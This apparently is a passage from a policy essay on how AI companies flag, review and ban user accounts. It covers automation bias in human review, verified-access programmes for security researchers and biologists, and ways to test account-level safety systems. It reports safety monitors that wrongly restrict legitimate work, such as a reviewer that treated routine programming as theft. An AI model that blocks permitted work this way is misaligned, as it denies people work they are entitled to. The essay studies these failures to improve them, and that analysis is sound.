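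Human review before a ban helps only if the reviewer can disagree with the software. Reviewers in the earlier example mistook 1 percent of the harmless flagged users for attackers, and 45 percent of the resulting bans were correct. If the reviewers deferred to the score and mistook 10 percent of the harmless users for attackers, they would ban about 10,000 harmless people along with the 810 attackers, and only 7.5 percent of the bans would be correct.

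The FDA cited this tendency, automation bias, when it proposed to regulate opioid risk scores. Reviewers at an AI company may find it especially hard to resist, because clearing someone who later kills would be a far more visible mistake than banning a harmless programmer. One remedy is to have reviewers read the conversation and record a judgement before they see the score. Another is to add accounts known to be harmless to the queue and count how many the reviewers judge to be risky. The extra accounts would slow the work a little, but managers could use the count to decide whether the reviews are worth paying for.

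Reading more conversations also gives users less privacy. The company can limit this by automating decisions about mild measures and using human reviewers only for serious ones. The software can also leave an account unclassified when the result is uncertain, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* discusses.

OpenAI promises human review for users with safety identifiers, and Anthropic requires human review of automated flags by default in its programme for security professionals. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, most customers can't use the programme through Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet support these reviews. Neither company has published how often its reviewers overrule the software.

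### Keep one flag from causing other damage

A stolen payment card, an account opened in the wrong country and a request for malware require different evidence and remedies. If a company combines them into one score, a failed payment could make an ordinary security question look more suspicious. Separate scores avoid this and make the company's ban statistics easier to interpret, but they can hide a real connection, because criminals use stolen cards. A sensible compromise is to keep the scores separate and let a human reviewer see all of them. The evidence for separation comes mostly from individual cases, such as the fault in OpenAI's abuse and fraud systems that wrongly restricted some Codex users.

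Letting banned users download their data reduces the harm of banning someone by mistake. Suppose a ban does 500 units of harm to a harmless user, and 200 of those come from losing their files. With an export, C falls to 300 and the threshold for a ban falls from 33 to 23 percent, so the company can act on weaker evidence without treating harmless people any worse overall. The company may need to withhold the flagged conversations, and if someone has hijacked the account, it should first check that the real owner is asking. Anthropic already allows exports after a ban, with some restrictions.

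Passing flags to other companies would stop some attackers from switching services. It would also stop harmless users from switching, which is their best remedy. Ryan Ward had a similar problem when he went from one pharmacy to the next and had the same score at each. Suppose a shared ban prevents twice as much harm as an ordinary one but does ten times as much harm to a harmless user. With B at 2,000 and C at 5,000, the threshold rises from 33 to 71 percent.

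Companies can avoid much of this harm by sharing evidence about attacks, such as fingerprints of malicious files or descriptions of a new trick, instead of verdicts about people. If they do share a person's name, a human should confirm the case first, and every company that received the flag should delete it after a successful appeal. Corrections become hard when one organisation holds the record and another refuses service, as the prescription databases show.

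### Letting professionals prove who they are

These measures do little for people whose legitimate work constantly resembles an attack. Such people need a way to give the company evidence that isn't in their requests. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme that OpenAI launched for this purpose in February. OpenAI added further levels of identity verification in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

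The programme, now also called Daybreak, has two levels. OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue to individuals and organisations for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking whether a fix works. Daybreak Red covers more aggressive but authorised work, such as penetration testing, and gives access to specialised models. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red.

Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. The key makes sense because anyone who steals a verified account also gets the extra capabilities. But if members lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys, they may never get the account back.

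Approval can make a large difference. OpenAI measured how often its models completed a request to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a security flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue approval, the rate rose from 5 to 90 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4 to 92 percent for GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI's current help page says that Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for Blue members and refuse less often only for Red members, so the 92 percent figure doesn't describe what Blue members get today.

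Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Individuals on a paid plan can apply for the lowest, while Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the highest. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked one researcher in the morning and the company approved them within three hours. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic may favour people with published work and a link to a known organisation, which would put talented beginners at a disadvantage.

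### What goes wrong with verified access

Some applicants have reported much longer waits. Vaughan mentions several who said they waited weeks for OpenAI's approval, and one who said false flags had blocked the verification process itself. These reports are from the first half of 2026, and the process may have improved since then.

Members can also lose their access by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited the affected members to apply again, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. If someone fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the result or explain the checks behind it. A programme meant to correct mistaken flags can therefore also restrict users by mistake, and give them even less explanation.

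Successful applicants still run into blocks. In an approval email that one member published, Anthropic (2026) warns that permitted work may trigger false positives and offers a form for reporting them. OpenAI tells approved members to contact support if its systems block a clearly defensive request.

Members also give up some privacy. They have to give Anthropic proof of identity, which excludes researchers who work under a pseudonym for their own safety. Anthropic also normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. It may then hold a person's real name together with details of unrepaired weaknesses in an employer's systems, which would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic exempts some existing customers from the retention requirement and plans to let eligible organisations store the data in infrastructure they control, though freelancers are less likely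 to have that option.

Verification can make people who can't get it look more suspicious. Suppose 10,000 harmless specialists and 100 attackers trigger the same alarms, so about 1 percent of the group are attackers. If 7,000 specialists and two attackers pass verification, attackers make up about 3 percent of the remaining 3,098 people, even though the 3,000 specialists among them haven't done anything new. Those specialists may be unverified because they are under 18 or live in a region where OpenAI doesn't offer the programme. A biologist working alone has no equivalent to Daybreak Blue, because OpenAI's access programme for biology accepts only organisations. Companies should therefore not penalise users more harshly for lacking verification.

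### How to test the whole system

A company needs to test the complete process, from the score to the response, because tests of individual messages can't show whether an account-level system treats people fairly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reported some related work, but apparently none of them has reported a full test of this kind on AI accounts.

| Test | What it would show | Closest step reported |
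|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Whom the system would flag in everyday use | OpenAI tests its monitors on selected difficult cases |
| Human review of random samples | How many flags are wrong and how many attackers the system misses | None from OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Error rates by policy area and user group | Who suffers most from the mistakes | OpenAI reports some request-level results separately for cyber and biology |
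| Randomised comparison of responses | Which response prevents most harm at least cost | None from OpenAI or Anthropic; Facebook studied its thresholds without randomising |

In a silent trial, the new system scores real accounts for several weeks but doesn't affect them. The old safeguards keep running, and investigators can still act if they discover a real attacker. The company compares the two systems' flags and looks closely at accounts that only the new one would restrict. A trial like this would probably have caught the July update that made Codex's Guardian reviewer suddenly treat routine programming as theft. However, the trial delays the new system's launch, and meanwhile the old system may miss attackers the new one would have caught.

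Next, reviewers should judge random samples of flagged and unflagged accounts without knowing which are which. The flagged sample gives the PPV. The unflagged sample is less informative because attackers are so rare. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged accounts and found no attackers, the true share could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or about 300,000 of 100 million accounts. The company should therefore sample much more heavily from just below the threshold, where missed attackers are more likely to be.

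It then has to correct for this choice by weighting the accounts. If reviewers read one in 100 of the accounts near the threshold but one in 100,000 of the rest, each reviewed account in the second group should count 1,000 times as much as one in the first. *Weighted metrics are required* makes the same point about medical studies that deliberately include extra patients with a disease. Testers can also run fake attacker accounts to measure sensitivity, but this will only show whether the system detects tricks the testers already know.

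The company should calculate the PPV and the false positive rate per account separately for hacking, biology, violence and fraud, because a good average can hide a poor result in a small category. It should also compare new users with long-standing ones, light users with heavy ones, and users of different languages. Members of verified access programmes would make a useful test group for security work, since the company has already checked who they are. If the system flagged a large share of them, it would probably do even worse with unverified specialists. Results for small groups are imprecise. With 200 flagged accounts, the margin of error for the PPV can reach 7 percentage points either way.

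Finally, the company can compare responses to the same flag by randomly giving some users with borderline flags a warning and an explanation, and others slower replies. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the main ethical problem with such experiments is that leaving some people unmoderated could expose others to harm, and malicious users might take advantage of it. An AI company could reduce this risk by blocking dangerous requests in every group and varying only the account penalty. It should exclude users suspected of planning serious violence or a biological attack from the experiment.

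If 20 percent of warned users break the rules again within 60 days, as Meta's figures suggest, the experiment would need only about 2,600 users in each group to detect a fall to 17 percent. Reviewers who don't know which response a user received should judge the later conversations, because a count of new flags could make users who had merely learned to avoid certain words look reformed. The company should also record appeals, cancelled subscriptions and abandoned harmless work, so that it doesn't choose the response that drives the most people away.

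Where random assignment would be too dangerous, the company can apply the Facebook study's method to an existing threshold. This requires a stable threshold and many accounts on both sides of it, which a company is more likely to have for spam than for biological weapons. With STORM, the Veterans Health Administration instead randomly chose which medical centres would expand their case reviews first. An AI company could similarly introduce human review across regions in a random order and see whether it reduces wrongful bans.

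Testing has to continue after launch, because one bad update can undo earlier work. A company could automatically pause new bans if their number suddenly doubles, and resume them once an engineer has found the reason. Attackers might try to trigger a pause by flooding the service with fake accounts, so request-level blocking should continue during the pause.
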